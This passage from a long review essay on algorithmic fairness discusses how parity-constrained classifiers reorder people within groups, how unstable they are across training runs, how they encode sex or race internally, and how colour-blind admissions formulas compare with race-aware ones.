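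On the census income data, exponentiated gradient reduction was 77.0% accurate, while learning fair representations, adversarial debiasing and reject-option classification were all between 81.7% and 83.2% accurate. Those three also had similar p% figures, between 90% and 93%, but reached them in different ways.

| Census income model | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27.9% | 8.8% |
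| Reject-option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% |

Reject-option classification got there by rejecting two thirds of the men whom the ordinary network had selected, and women gained nothing. Learning fair representations doubled the share of women selected. These two methods could hardly have changed the same people, whatever features they used. (In the study by Goethals and colleagues, a method of the same name selected 39.3% of people on the same census data. The name of a method evidently says little about who will gain from it.)

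Some changes also worked against parity, with women losing a favourable decision or men gaining one. On the census income data, these made up over 37% of the changes under exponentiated gradient reduction and 15% under learning fair representations. Krco and colleagues suggest that many of them are side effects of larger changes needed to keep accuracy high. They are at least consistent with reordering within groups, because a method that raises women's selection rate while rejecting some women who were previously accepted must be changing how women rank relative to one another.

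The gains were also uneven by age. Among people under about 26, the p% figure stayed below 50% for nearly all the methods, although every model did well on the data as a whole.

### What changes when only the random seed changes

Krco and colleagues also trained each fair model ten times. The table shows the share of people for whom the decision about them changed in an average run, then the share for whom it changed in all ten.

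| Method | Census income | Dutch census | Florida defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-group thresholds | 8.57% / 8.49% | 18.20% / 17.32% | 15.98% / 13.52% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% / 4.15% | 20.71% / 12.96% | 16.54% / 1.51% |
| Fair representations | 11.66% / 2.40% | 25.75% / 4.57% | 24.51% / 3.25% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.89% / 0.06% | 27.35% / 0.01% | 31.12% / 29.70% |

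Per-group thresholds affected nearly the same people in every run, and reject-option classification, which involves no randomness, affected exactly the same people. With the method "learning fair representations" on the census income data, only about a fifth of the people affected in a typical run were affected in every run.

Those 2.40% are still far more than chance would produce. If each run had picked its 11.66% at random, practically nobody would have been picked in all ten. So the method seems to move a core group of people reliably, while the outcome for a larger group depends on the run.

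Exponentiated gradient reduction has almost no core on the two census datasets, probably because its decisions are partly random. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) explain in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for fairness methods, that a classifier can output a probability and then use it to draw a yes-or-no decision at random. Two people with identical features can then get different decisions from the same model.

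These figures don't show whether the fairness condition caused the instability, because Krco and colleagues don't report how much an ordinary network varies. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They trained ten ordinary classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, then applied fairness methods to each.

On records from a long-running study of American high-school students, the ten ordinary classifiers mostly agreed about each student's performance. After a fairness intervention, the predictions stayed consistent for roughly half the students, but for 20% they were like a coin flip. In data on 50,000 candidates for Brazilian college entrance, the interventions cut the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made scores steadier for the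 more stable half of candidates and much less steady for the rest. A third produced models that agreed on 90% of candidates, so the instability depends on the method.

Most of these tests imposed equalized odds, which requires the same true positive and false positive rates in each group. Demographic parity might produce more or less instability.

A fairness condition can increase disagreement between equally accurate models, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues show this with a small example in which a classifier accepts everyone above a cutoff on a single feature. Without a fairness condition, the one best cutoff is 0, with an average gap in error rates of 0.15. If the gap may not exceed 0.1, that cutoff is no longer allowed, and two others tie for the best accuracy. Anyone who falls between those two cutoffs is accepted by one classifier and rejected by the other.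 Both classifiers rank people by the same feature, so arbitrariness can arise without any change in the ranking.

They also prove that models can give conflicting predictions for many people even when all the models are accurate, and equally accurate across groups. For example, if twenty models were each wrong about a different 5% of every group, each would be 95% accurate for every group, yet every person would get a wrong prediction from one model and a correct one from the other nineteen.

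That is a worst case, and real models may be far from it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that many similarly accurate models with comparable gaps in error rates can agree with each other far more than the theoretical minimum. The survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites evidence that fairness constraints can increase disagreement, but also an argument that they need not. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness measures also varied substantially between training runs, and traced this to randomness in the training.

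Long and colleagues found that averaging 17 fair models on the American data, or 30 on the Brazilian data, reduced the variation in scores to that of single ordinary classifiers. The averaged models stayed fair in these experiments, though the researchers have no proof that this must happen.

When equally good models disagree, the designer can also choose among them. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) discusses the case for searching equally accurate models for a fairer one. A designer could similarly search equally fair and accurate models for the one that changes people's ranking least.

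### Telling a proxy effect from noise

A low tau or a long list of changed decisions shows that a method has altered the ranking or the selection, but random variation can do the same without any proxy. None of these three studies separates changes caused by proxies from random variation. Goethals and colleagues compare one trained network with another, but don't report the tau between the first network and a retrained version of it. Krco and colleagues allow their models to use the protected attribute when making decisions, which made proxies less useful. Long and colleagues do have a baseline for random variation, but they don't examine which features explain the changes.

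Krco and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the people affected by one fairness method from those affected by another, but found no consistency in the features when they retrained the methods and repeated the analysis. In their initial analysis of women in the census income data, marital status, relationship type and education best distinguished those affected by learning fair representations from those affected by adversarial debiasing. Marital status and relationship type are strong clues to sex in these data, so this result could easily be mistaken for a proxy effect.

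Averaging offers a way to separate the two explanations. An investigator could train 30 ordinary models and 30 constrained ones with different seeds, average the scores in each set, and select the same number of people from both averages. Most of the noise would cancel out, while a steady preference for a proxy would remain. A second set of 30 ordinary models would show how many reversals to expect from the noise that was left. (Researchers have measured a retraining baseline for image classifiers, but these comparisons of tabular data lack one.)

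The next step would be to compare only women with similar original scores. If a proxy effect is at work, rather than noise, the women whose features look more typical of women should move up, as in the graduate admissions experiment. If that pattern appears, removing the suspected features and retraining would help show which ones mattered.

In *Social norm bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues applied a similar idea to online biographies, measuring how closely a classifier's occupation predictions followed gender norms in the wording. An earlier version, *Are You Man Enough?*, reports that in male-dominated occupations, fairness-aware classifiers favoured biographies written in more masculine language. A consistent link with gendered wording is hard to attribute to the random seed. But this link runs in the opposite direction to the bonus for long hair in the simulated hiring data, and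 it may be a bias that the fairness method failed to remove. Comparing the link's strength before and after the intervention would show how much the method changed it.

A few interventions explicitly include a guess about group membership in their formula. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes one for student predictions. It combines the output of a group-membership classifier with the model's confidence, and switches the prediction whenever the result exceeds a threshold.

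### When the original ranking was already wrong

Even a proven proxy effect may be an improvement. All these studies measure reordering against a model trained on past decisions, which may have misranked women relative to each other.

Goethals and colleagues prove a theorem about when reordering is warranted. They assume that each person has an unobservable fair probability of success and a score that reflects biased data as accurately as possible. In their example, women's scores are 10% too low at every level of education. As with the planted rejections in the admissions data, a lower cutoff for women (0.45, against 0.50 for men) corrects the bias without reordering anyone.

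The theorem generalizes the example. Separate cutoffs for each group on the biased score can reproduce every best decision under the fair probabilities if and only if the bias preserves the order within each group. When it does, and the designer may use the protected attribute, there is no practical reason to reorder anyone. Otherwise separate cutoffs are not enough, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular method reorders people correctly.

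Favier and Calders (2024) set out the fuller theory in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* and give an example where the order is not preserved. In the example, a CV-screening model unfairly favours men. One man refers to himself as "he" and another as "I". The model may favour the first because his sex is easier to detect, and fairness would then seem to require moving the second man up relative to the first.

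They also object to the claim that separate cutoffs are the best possible rule. The proofs of that claim measure accuracy against the recorded labels. Treating the most accurate rule as the fairest, they argue, already assumes that the bias did not change how people rank within their own group. They call the result tautological, which seems right as a point about fairness.

Goethals and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that reordering people contradicts training methods' aim of staying faithful to the data. A group-blind method with a fixed number of posts often cannot avoid reordering people, as the overlap argument showed. They accept that separate cutoffs may be unlawful or impossible in some settings, and that a method that reorders people may then be the better option.

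Under a group-blind rule, the defence of reordering is in fact stronger than the theorem suggests. Let $m$ be the fair probability of success for someone with given features, the same for men and women who share them. Suppose past managers took an amount $\delta$ off the chances of every woman. As with the planted rejections, a model that cannot see sex spreads the penalty according to $q$, the chance that someone with those features is a woman, and learns $m-\delta q$. With equal numbers of men and women, the best group-blind rule adds $\lambda(4q-2)$, so the total is

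$$m-\delta q+\lambda(4q-2)=m+(4\lambda-\delta)\,q-2\lambda$$

If $\lambda=\delta/4$, the term with $q$ disappears and the rule ranks everyone by their fair probability. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.2 and two women each have a fair probability of 0.60, with $q$ at 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The biased model gives them 0.42 and 0.54. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the first gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.04, so both end up at 0.50. Comparing the two rankings would show a proxy effect, but that effect would be exactly the correction the biased ranking needed.

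But the designer raises $\lambda$ until the selection rates are equal, rather than choosing it to match the harm. This gives the right value only if the fair probabilities would select men and women at equal rates. They would not in the simulated hiring data, where any bonus for long hair made the ranking worse. Someone who has only the biased records may be unable to tell the two cases apart. *From Implicit to Explicit Assumptions* (Favier and Calders, 2025) argues that choosing the right model is difficult unless the designer states what kind of bias the data contain.

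Researchers can check whether a method repairs bias if they have both biased and fair labels for the same people. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, took data with little discrimination, added known biases, trained models on the biased data and tested them on fair data. In those tests, they found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, or between fairness to groups and fairness to individuals. Their label bias is a fixed penalty for the disadvantaged group plus random noise. The penalty preserves the order within each group, so the study provides little evidence about cases like the two men's CVs.

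A dataset from Lenders and Calders (2022) may be better suited to that question. They asked people to predict how students had done in an exam, and used the predictions as biased labels and the real results as fair ones. They reasoned that every student had a chance to show their ability in the exam, while not all job applicants get that chance. ABCFair includes 856 of these records. Legast and colleagues report that in early experiments on the data, some fairness methods that did well on the biased labels did worse on the real results. Comparing students of the same sex would show whether the students a method moves up are the ones people had underrated.

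## Tests of what fair neural networks encode about race and sex

Comparing two lists of selected people shows how the selections differ, but not whether the classifier inferred anyone's sex. To find out, researchers have examined the internal workings of neural networks, mostly ones that classify photographs of faces.

### Linear probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The network usually decides by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer and accepting the case if the sum is above zero. To test whether those numbers carry information about sex, a researcher freezes the network, feeds it photographs of people whose sex is on record, and collects the last-layer numbers for each photograph. The researcher then fits a second weighted sum, called a linear probe, to predict sex from the same numbers.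 The probe's accuracy on new photographs measures how plainly the last layer encodes sex.

A more flexible probe might find more information about race and sex, but a linear probe suits the question because it takes a weighted sum, as the network does when it makes its decision. If a linear probe can recover sex, the network can apply different cutoffs to men and women by changing only its final weights.

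A network could satisfy demographic parity with a last layer that contains no information about sex. It could also separate men from women in that layer and treat them differently. Enforcing parity more strictly should make a probe that predicts sex from that layer less accurate if networks remove the information, and more accurate if they separate the groups.

### Sex becomes easier to recover as the penalty rises

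Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, ran this test on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They picked nine labels and paired each with every other, using one as the thing to predict and the other as the protected attribute, which gives 72 tasks. For each task they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, at twelve strengths of a fairness penalty:

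$$\lambda\,\big(\text{average output for group 1}-\text{average output for group 0}\big)^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty for a gap between the groups. The researchers fitted a probe to each network and used Kendall's tau to check whether the probe's accuracy rose with $\lambda$.

The correlation was positive in 71 of the 72 tasks, with p below 0.05 in 62. The negative correlation was not significant (p = 0.64). If the penalty had no effect, roughly half of the correlations would be positive and three or four would be significant. The tasks are not independent, because they share the same photographs and nine labels, but chance is still a poor explanation for these results.

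Tau measures how consistently the probe improved, and a consistent improvement can be small. When the network predicted "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points to 98%, so it was already around 90% with no penalty.

The pattern also appeared with massaging, the relabelling method from Kamiran and Calders, most clearly when the protected attribute was "male". It appeared for race and gender in a second dataset, FairFace, which has 108,501 photographs. It was weaker, with fewer significant correlations, in a smaller network trained with the absolute gap as the penalty instead of the squared gap.

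These results do not show that the networks used sex to make decisions. Lohaus and colleagues note that earlier work found image networks learn traits they were not trained to predict, such as race in a network trained to predict gender. The rise with $\lambda$ is stronger evidence than the high accuracy because only the penalty changed, but a network might still separate men from women as a side effect of something else.

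### A network with two heads

To get at use, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that uses sex openly and compared it with the fair ones. It has two outputs, or heads, on the same last layer. One head, $f$, predicts the target, such as "attractive". The other, $g$, predicts the protected attribute, with values near 1 for men and near 0 for women. After training, they combine the two:

$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2$$

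Suppose $a_1$ is 2 and $a_2$ is −0.5. A woman, with $g$ at 0, needs $f$ above 0.5, while a man, with $g$ at 1, needs only $f$ above −1.5. The network is applying a separate threshold to each group, but it infers the group from the photograph. The formula has the same form as the best group-blind rule, which adds a bonus based on the estimated chance of belonging to a group.

Both heads are weighted sums of the same last-layer numbers, so they can be merged into one head. If a number has a weight of 0.3 in $f$ and 0.1 in $g$, and $a_1$ is 2, its weight in the merged head is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

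The merged network has the same architecture as an ordinary one, so inspecting the architecture would not reveal that it contains a sex detector. *OxonFair* (2024), a later fairness toolkit, offers the same kind of merger for neural networks.

The two-headed model was better at reaching parity than the methods it was meant to imitate. With "male" as the protected attribute, it could cut the selection-rate gap by 80% on all eight prediction targets, while massaging could do so on four and the penalty on one. Its accuracy stayed close to that of the per-group thresholds from Lipton and colleagues, which need each person's recorded sex. For the target "attractive", with the gap cut by 80%, accuracy was 77.0% for the two-headed model and 77.2% for the thresholds.

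For each fair network, Lohaus and colleagues looked for values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ that made the two-headed model copy its decisions. As a baseline, they measured how closely a retrained network matched the original. On the "attractive" task, the two-headed model matched a fair network about as well as a retrained fair network did. Subtracting a multiple of $g$ from the fair network's output also recovered the decisions of a network with no fairness penalty, to within the retraining baseline.

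With the smaller network, the recovery of unconstrained decisions fell slightly short of the baseline, and so did the copies of the most strictly massaged networks on the "smiling" task.

These results are better evidence than the probe of how the networks use sex, because they show that a fair network differs from an unfair one by something close to a shift in favour of one sex. Some of the agreement was to be expected, though. When a photograph reveals a person's sex, the most accurate way to reach parity is to set a separate cutoff for each sex, so any well-trained fair network should end up close to doing that. Lohaus and colleagues suggest that all the methods may simply flip the decisions the original network was least sure about.

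### Swapping the group signal

Once they had a good copy, they tested whether the network's decisions would change if its encoding of a person's sex were switched. For each person in the test set, they replaced $g$ with the median value for the other group and checked whether the decision changed.

In the fairest networks trained with the penalty, the swap changed up to about 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% after retraining with a new seed. The share changed by the swap grew as the penalty rose. With massaging on the smaller network, it reached 35%. One sex only gained from the swap and the other only lost, whereas retraining noise would have moved people both ways.

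Running the same test on the pool of twenty helps interpret the 30%. With cutoffs of 75 for men and 65 for women, swapping a person's sex changes the decision for anyone who scores between the two. Those are the men with 74 and 71 and the women with 68 and 66, four of the twenty, or 20%. The swap figure is the share of people who score between the two cutoffs, so it measures how far apart the cutoffs are.

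The probe shows only that sex is available in the last layer. The swap measures how many decisions would depend on it, but only in the copy. Lohaus and colleagues did not directly test the fair network by altering its internal sex signal and observing its decisions. They also caution that they cannot say sex decided the outcome for any particular person, because retraining might have changed that person's decision anyway.

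The test was inconclusive for "smiling". The penalty narrowed the gap only from 15 points to 10, which left little for the test to detect. The swap changed few decisions, and the result was hard to tell apart from retraining noise. This case therefore doesn't count against the main finding, but it limits that finding to networks whose decisions the fairness condition has substantially changed.

### Photographs and application records

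The main result comes from photographs, in which sex is almost fully visible, whereas hiring and admissions records often reveal it only weakly. A classifier could predict sex from CelebA photographs with about 98% accuracy, but predicting it from the graduate admissions records that Lipton and colleagues used gave an AUC of 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

On photographs, 94% of the values of $g$ fell within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so nearly every woman received the same adjustment and the order among women hardly changed. The exceptions are people whose sex the network misclassified or could not classify clearly. In the pool of twenty, a man scoring 71 whom the network misclassified as a woman would be selected ahead of a man scoring 74. At 98% accuracy, the network misclassifies about one person in fifty. The study therefore gives strong evidence that fair networks can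 detect and use sex, but the networks it examined probably reordered people within each sex far less than a model with weaker clues to sex would.

The swap would also be harder to interpret on application records. In the simulated hiring data, where hair length was the proxy, the rejected woman with 13 years of experience had a hair length of 5, while the average for men was 7.8. Giving her the average man's hair would lengthen her hair and raise her score from 16.1 to 17.8. Other women would lose points from the same swap, so the test could no longer separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of being an unusual woman.

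### Biographies and résumés

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies. The biographies came from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which found that classifiers still relied on proxies for gender after names and pronouns were removed.

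Orgad and colleagues changed the training data in three ways. Oversampling repeats biographies, and subsampling drops them, until each occupation has as many women as men. Scrubbing removes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". The probe's compression score is how many times shorter a list of everyone's gender becomes when the probe is used to encode it, so a higher score means gender is easier to extract. They measured bias as the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model recognises women than men in that occupation.

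| Training data | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining only the last layer on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Oversampling doubled the compression score, which resembles the result on photographs. But RoBERTa scored 10.12 before any training on occupations, and ordinary training lowered that to 4.12, so oversampling may have preserved information about gender rather than added it.

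Subsampling cut the bias by more than half but left gender about as easy to extract as before. When Orgad and colleagues retrained the last layer on the original data, most of the bias came back. The improvement had been in the last layer's weights, and they call it superficial. Their results do not show whether that layer used gender to compensate, as the two-headed model does, or ignored it because using it does not help prediction on subsampled data. A probe would give the same result in both cases.

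Other work on text has produced mixed results. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder they pushed a language model away from a bias, the more its inner layers encoded that bias. This looks like the pattern in the photographs, but they studied accidental regularities in language datasets, not sex or race. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) links how a language model internally represents the gender of first names to its errors in predicting occupations, though with "some inconsistencies".

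For résumés, there is a test that edits the model itself. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whom to interview. When the instructions included details about a real company, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates. For four open models, the researchers then located a direction $u$ in each layer along which the model's internal numbers $v$ differed between groups, and moved everyone to the midpoint $b$:

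$$v' = v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

If one group averaged 4 along this direction and the other 1, the edit would set everyone to 2.5. It brought the differences in interview rates below 2.5%, and usually below 1%.

The edit also worked when the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly white college, although the researchers had found the direction using other data. They acknowledge that college membership signals more than race, but an edit based on explicit racial cues should not have removed the effect of, for example, prestige. This is good evidence that the models used the college as a proxy for race. The models had no parity constraint, however, so it remains open whether the same edit would undo the decisions of a parity-trained résumé classifier.

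Anonymised résumés can still contain clues to ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, created 4,000 variants of 100 résumés for the Singapore job market and tested 18 language models on them. Language markers were enough to infer a candidate's ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped to infer gender.

### Recovering protected attributes from fair models

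Privacy researchers have also asked whether a model's fairness helps an outsider find out who belongs to which group. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for tabular data. The attacker knows every column of the training data except sex, guesses each person's sex from those columns, and then corrects the guesses using the knowledge that the model satisfies parity.

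Suppose a fair classifier selects four men and four women from the pool of twenty. An attacker guesses that six of the eight people selected and four of the twelve rejected are men. Those guesses cannot all be right, because they imply selection rates of 60% for men and 20% for women, and a fair classifier would select both at the same rate. The smallest correction is to relabel two of the selected people from men to women and two of the rejected people from women to men, starting with the least certain guesses.

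This correction raised the attacker's accuracy on sex from 80.8% to 85.1% on the census income data, and on race from 69.0% to 75.6% on Texas census records. The models in both cases used per-group thresholds. The gain was up to 6 points against exponentiated gradient reduction, which can run without the protected attribute at the time of decision. An attacker who had to estimate the fairness condition still reached 84.8% on the income data, so keeping it secret hardly helped.

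It would be easy to read this as proof that fair models encode sex, but the attack never looks inside the model. It needs only a list of decisions and the fact that the rates are equal. Giving the attacker the model's decisions for the first guess added little in most of the tests, and making the model fairer did not make that first guess noticeably better. What leaks is a fact about the groups as a whole. (The starting figure of 80.8% is informative in its own right. About two thirds of the people in the income data are men, so sex is much less visible there than in a photograph, even with marital status among the columns.)

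Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined networks' internal features in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, and their result seems to contradict that of Lohaus and colleagues. They trained small image networks on data in which one sex outnumbered the other nine to one, then trained fairer versions. An attack on the last feature layer, which amounts to a probe, did slightly worse on the fairer networks.

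| Photographs | Accuracy on sex, biased network | Fair network | Both networks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| UTKFace | 84.5% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| FairFace | 68.3% | 67.8% | 73.6% |

The drops are about the size of the variation between runs, but accuracy also fell in all four further tests with other attributes. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the difference in method. Tian and colleagues used fair mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different groups to make the network's representation more neutral, and they measured fairness by error rates instead of selection rates. A parity penalty like the one in the CelebA experiments requires only equal outputs, so the network can still separate the groups internally.

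The last column fits the two-headed model well. If a fair network's output is roughly the original output plus a multiple of $g$, comparing the two outputs should expose $g$. On CelebA, an attacker who saw only the biased network's output scores identified sex with 56.5% accuracy. With only the fair network's scores, accuracy was 47.5%, no better than guessing. With both sets of scores, it was 75.2%. An employer that replaces a biased model with a fair one, and lets outsiders query both, may reveal more about applicants than either model alone.

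### Methods that erase group information

Some fairness methods, such as adversarial debiasing, try to remove the protected attribute from the network's internal representation. Lohaus and colleagues did not test such methods and do not expect their findings to hold for them, at least in the last layer. They consider it an open question whether earlier layers still separate the groups.

The available evidence mostly supports that expectation. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) reports that adversarial debiasing cut an attack's accuracy to about 50%, equivalent to random guessing, on every dataset tested, and proves a matching bound. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) derives a separate limit on leakage for each protected attribute in models that nearly satisfy equalized odds. However, a failed attack is weaker evidence of erasure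 when the attacker sees only outputs. In the CelebA tests by Tian and colleagues, the fair network's scores revealed nothing about sex, but its last layer still revealed it with 82.9% accuracy.

Karvonen and Marks describe a method called LEACE, which defeats every linear probe at once by giving men and women the same average representation. Every weighted sum of the representation's numbers then also has the same average for both groups, so a linear probe has no difference in averages to use. The covariance constraint from Zafar and colleagues requires equal group averages for a single score.

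The simulated hiring data suggest that a network could pass this test and still have hidden proxy effects. Linear erasure removes every weighted sum of experience and hair length whose average differs between the sexes. That leaves only one such sum, up to scale, and it is the same score that the covariance constraint produced. A linear probe would do no better than guessing at predicting sex from this score, yet the score still ranks some long-haired women above short-haired women with years more experience.

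## Simulated admissions policies on student and applicant records

An admissions formula is easier to inspect than a neural network because anyone can read its weights. Economists have used such formulas to estimate what is lost by pursuing racial diversity without considering race. They use real students' records to simulate a group-blind policy and a group-aware one with the same diversity target, then compare the students each would select.

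### Keeping half of a college class

In *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006; journal version 2008) used the records of students who entered seven selective American colleges in 1989. They imagined each college could keep only half of its class but aimed to maintain its percentage of Black students.

For each college they fitted two linear regressions. One predicts a student's class rank after four years from SAT scores, high-school rank, parents' education, relatives among the alumni and the income and racial mix of the home ZIP code. The other uses the same traits to predict whether the student is Black. The colour-blind college then ranks everyone by

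$$\text{predicted class rank}+\theta\times\text{predicted chance of being Black}$$

and raises $\theta$ until it keeps enough Black students. This is an admissions formula and not a classifier trained under a parity constraint, but it has the same form as the best group-blind rule.

At one of the research universities, which the paper calls College E, $\theta$ is about 68. A rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of being Black therefore counts as much as 6.8 percentile points of class rank.

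| Trait | Points for predicted performance alone | Points under the colour-blind formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more points on SAT maths | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| 100 more points on SAT verbal | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 percentiles higher in high school | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Mother went to college | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| Father went to college | 5.5 | −0.6 |
| ZIP code 100% Black instead of 0% | −9.3 | 34.2 |

In the colour-blind formula for College E, maths scores predict good grades but also predict that a student is not Black, and the two effects almost exactly cancel. At four of the seven colleges, a higher maths score lowers a student's chance of a place. The racial mix of a student's ZIP code changes from a small penalty to the largest bonus in the formula. The weight on high-school grades rises at three colleges and falls at four in Fryer and colleagues' table, although they write that the colour-blind formula increases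 it.

The new weights change how Black students rank against each other. Suppose two Black students apply to College E. The first scored 100 points higher in maths than the second, has a father who went to college, and lives in a ZIP code that is 5% Black. The second student's father did not go to college, and her ZIP code is 45% Black. The first student is about 16 points ahead on predicted performance, and she would keep that lead if each race had a separate cutoff. Under the colour-blind formula, she is about 15 points behind.

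To measure any loss in academic performance, Fryer and colleagues averaged the predicted class rank of the students each policy would keep, and set the average with no affirmative action at 100.

| Policy | Average predicted performance |
|---|---|
| No affirmative action | 100 |
| Separate cutoffs by race | 98.7 |
| No affirmative action, high-school rank ignored | 98.6 |
| No affirmative action, SAT scores ignored | 96.9 |
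| Best colour-blind formula | 96.2 |
| Random selection | 83.6 |

Affirmative action with separate cutoffs leads to a loss of 1.3 points, and the colour-blind formula adds another 2.5. The paper calls this added loss comparable to the 3.1 points the colleges would lose by ignoring test scores. The loss is modest. Class ranks average about 50, and the students kept would have an average predicted rank of roughly 60 with no affirmative action, 59 with separate cutoffs and 57.5 with the colour-blind formula.

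Almost all of the extra loss in the average must come from choosing different people within each group, because the group totals barely differ. Across the seven colleges, both forms of affirmative action keep 249 Black students. Out of about 3,500 students, the colour-blind formula keeps 13 more Hispanic students, 4 more Asian students and 15 fewer white students than the other form. This explanation is inferred from the totals, because the paper doesn't count how many individuals change places.

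The cost varies a good deal between colleges. At College B it is under one point, because five Black students would have kept their places on predicted performance and the target was only twelve. At College D, a small liberal arts college, none would have, and the target was sixteen. There $\theta$ has to rise to about 113, and colour-blindness costs 6.6 points. (The weight printed for the Black share of College D's ZIP codes, 11.8, seems to be a slip. It matches the formula only with College C's value of $\theta$, and College D's own value gives about 48.6.)

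### Better proxies, smaller losses

*Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2003), an earlier version of the study, reports a loss under colour-blind policies four to five times that under race-conscious ones. In the later version, the ratio is about three, with losses of 3.8 and 1.3 points.

The most likely reason is that the 2003 version used fewer proxies. It included test scores, high-school rank, parents' education and the income of the ZIP code, but not the racial mix of the ZIP code or alumni relatives. When the later version added these, the regression that predicts race fitted better and the loss from the colour-blind formula fell at all seven colleges. At the college with the largest loss, it fell from 14.7 points to 9.2. The regression for class rank gained the same variables, so better prediction of race may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is what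 the theory of group-blind rules predicts, and Fryer and colleagues expect the loss to shrink towards zero as a college adds variables that correlate with race.

A colour-blind formula was bound to do worse, so only the size of the loss is an empirical finding, and the data limit how far anyone can trust it. The records cover only students who had already enrolled, so the weakest applicants are missing, which is why even random selection loses only 16 points. Students who got in with low test scores probably had strengths that the records leave out, such as an outstanding essay. The estimates are too high if Black and white applicants in the full pool resemble each other more than the enrolled students do, and too low if they resemble each other less. Fryer and colleagues say they have no compelling remedy, but when they varied the share of students each college could keep from 10% to 90%,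 the relative loss from colour-blindness hardly changed except at College D.

### Misranking without any diversity target

Fryer and colleagues used the same regression, which excluded race, to predict class rank under every policy. This isolates the loss from shifting weight to proxies, but it omits a second loss from ignoring race, which occurs even when no one is aiming for parity.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a firm that predicts employees' future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative about men, but the managers give every woman the lowest mark. A model that cannot use sex has to count a low rating against anyone who receives it, so it underestimates the women, whereas a model that can use sex learns to ignore the women's ratings. Admissions offices face the same difficulty with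 test scores. An applicant from a poor and violent neighbourhood who scores 1,100 on the SAT has probably overcome more than one from a rich suburb with the same score, but a model without data on their circumstances must treat the two scores alike.

Every woman in the example gets the same rating, so the blind model lowers all their scores together, and a lower cutoff for women would undo most of the damage. If the misleading feature varies within a group, as elective courses did in Ho and Xiang's hypothetical company, the blind model also ranks the group's members in the wrong order, which changing the cutoff can't correct.

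Kleinberg and colleagues simulated admissions decisions with prediction models trained on a nationally representative sample of American teenagers. The other studies used formulas rather than trained models, but these models have no parity constraint. At the same level of expected grades, Black students could make up a substantially larger share of those admitted under the race-aware model than under the race-blind one. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), an earlier paper by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues on the same exercise, recommends that a university that cares about equity fit the most accurate model it can, with race included, and express its preference in the cutoffs.

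If a university sets separate cutoffs under both models and admits the same number from each group, the race-aware model can do better only by ranking people better within the groups. The result is therefore evidence from real records that leaving race out of a model can misrank people, not that a parity constraint does. The data also have a gap, because college grades exist only for teenagers who went to college. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as a general risk of learning from past selections.

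### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

Chicago offers something closer to a real test because its school district did replace racial quotas with a race-neutral formula. The district's selective high schools rank applicants by a composite of seventh-grade marks, a state test and an entrance exam. Until 2009 the district capped the number of white students at each school. Since 2010 it has sorted the city's census tracts into four tiers by social and economic conditions. In the 2013–14 admissions round, it based the tiers on six measures: family income, adult education, home ownership, single-parent households, households whose first language is not English, and test scores at the local elementary school. Each high school filled 30% of its places by composite score alone and divided the other 70% equally among the tiers, taking the highest scorers within each.

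*The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action* (Ellison and Pathak, 2016) uses the files of 16,818 applicants from that round, the full pool, which Fryer and colleagues lacked. It studies the two most competitive schools, Walter Payton and Northside, where Ellison and Pathak could rerun admissions under other rules.

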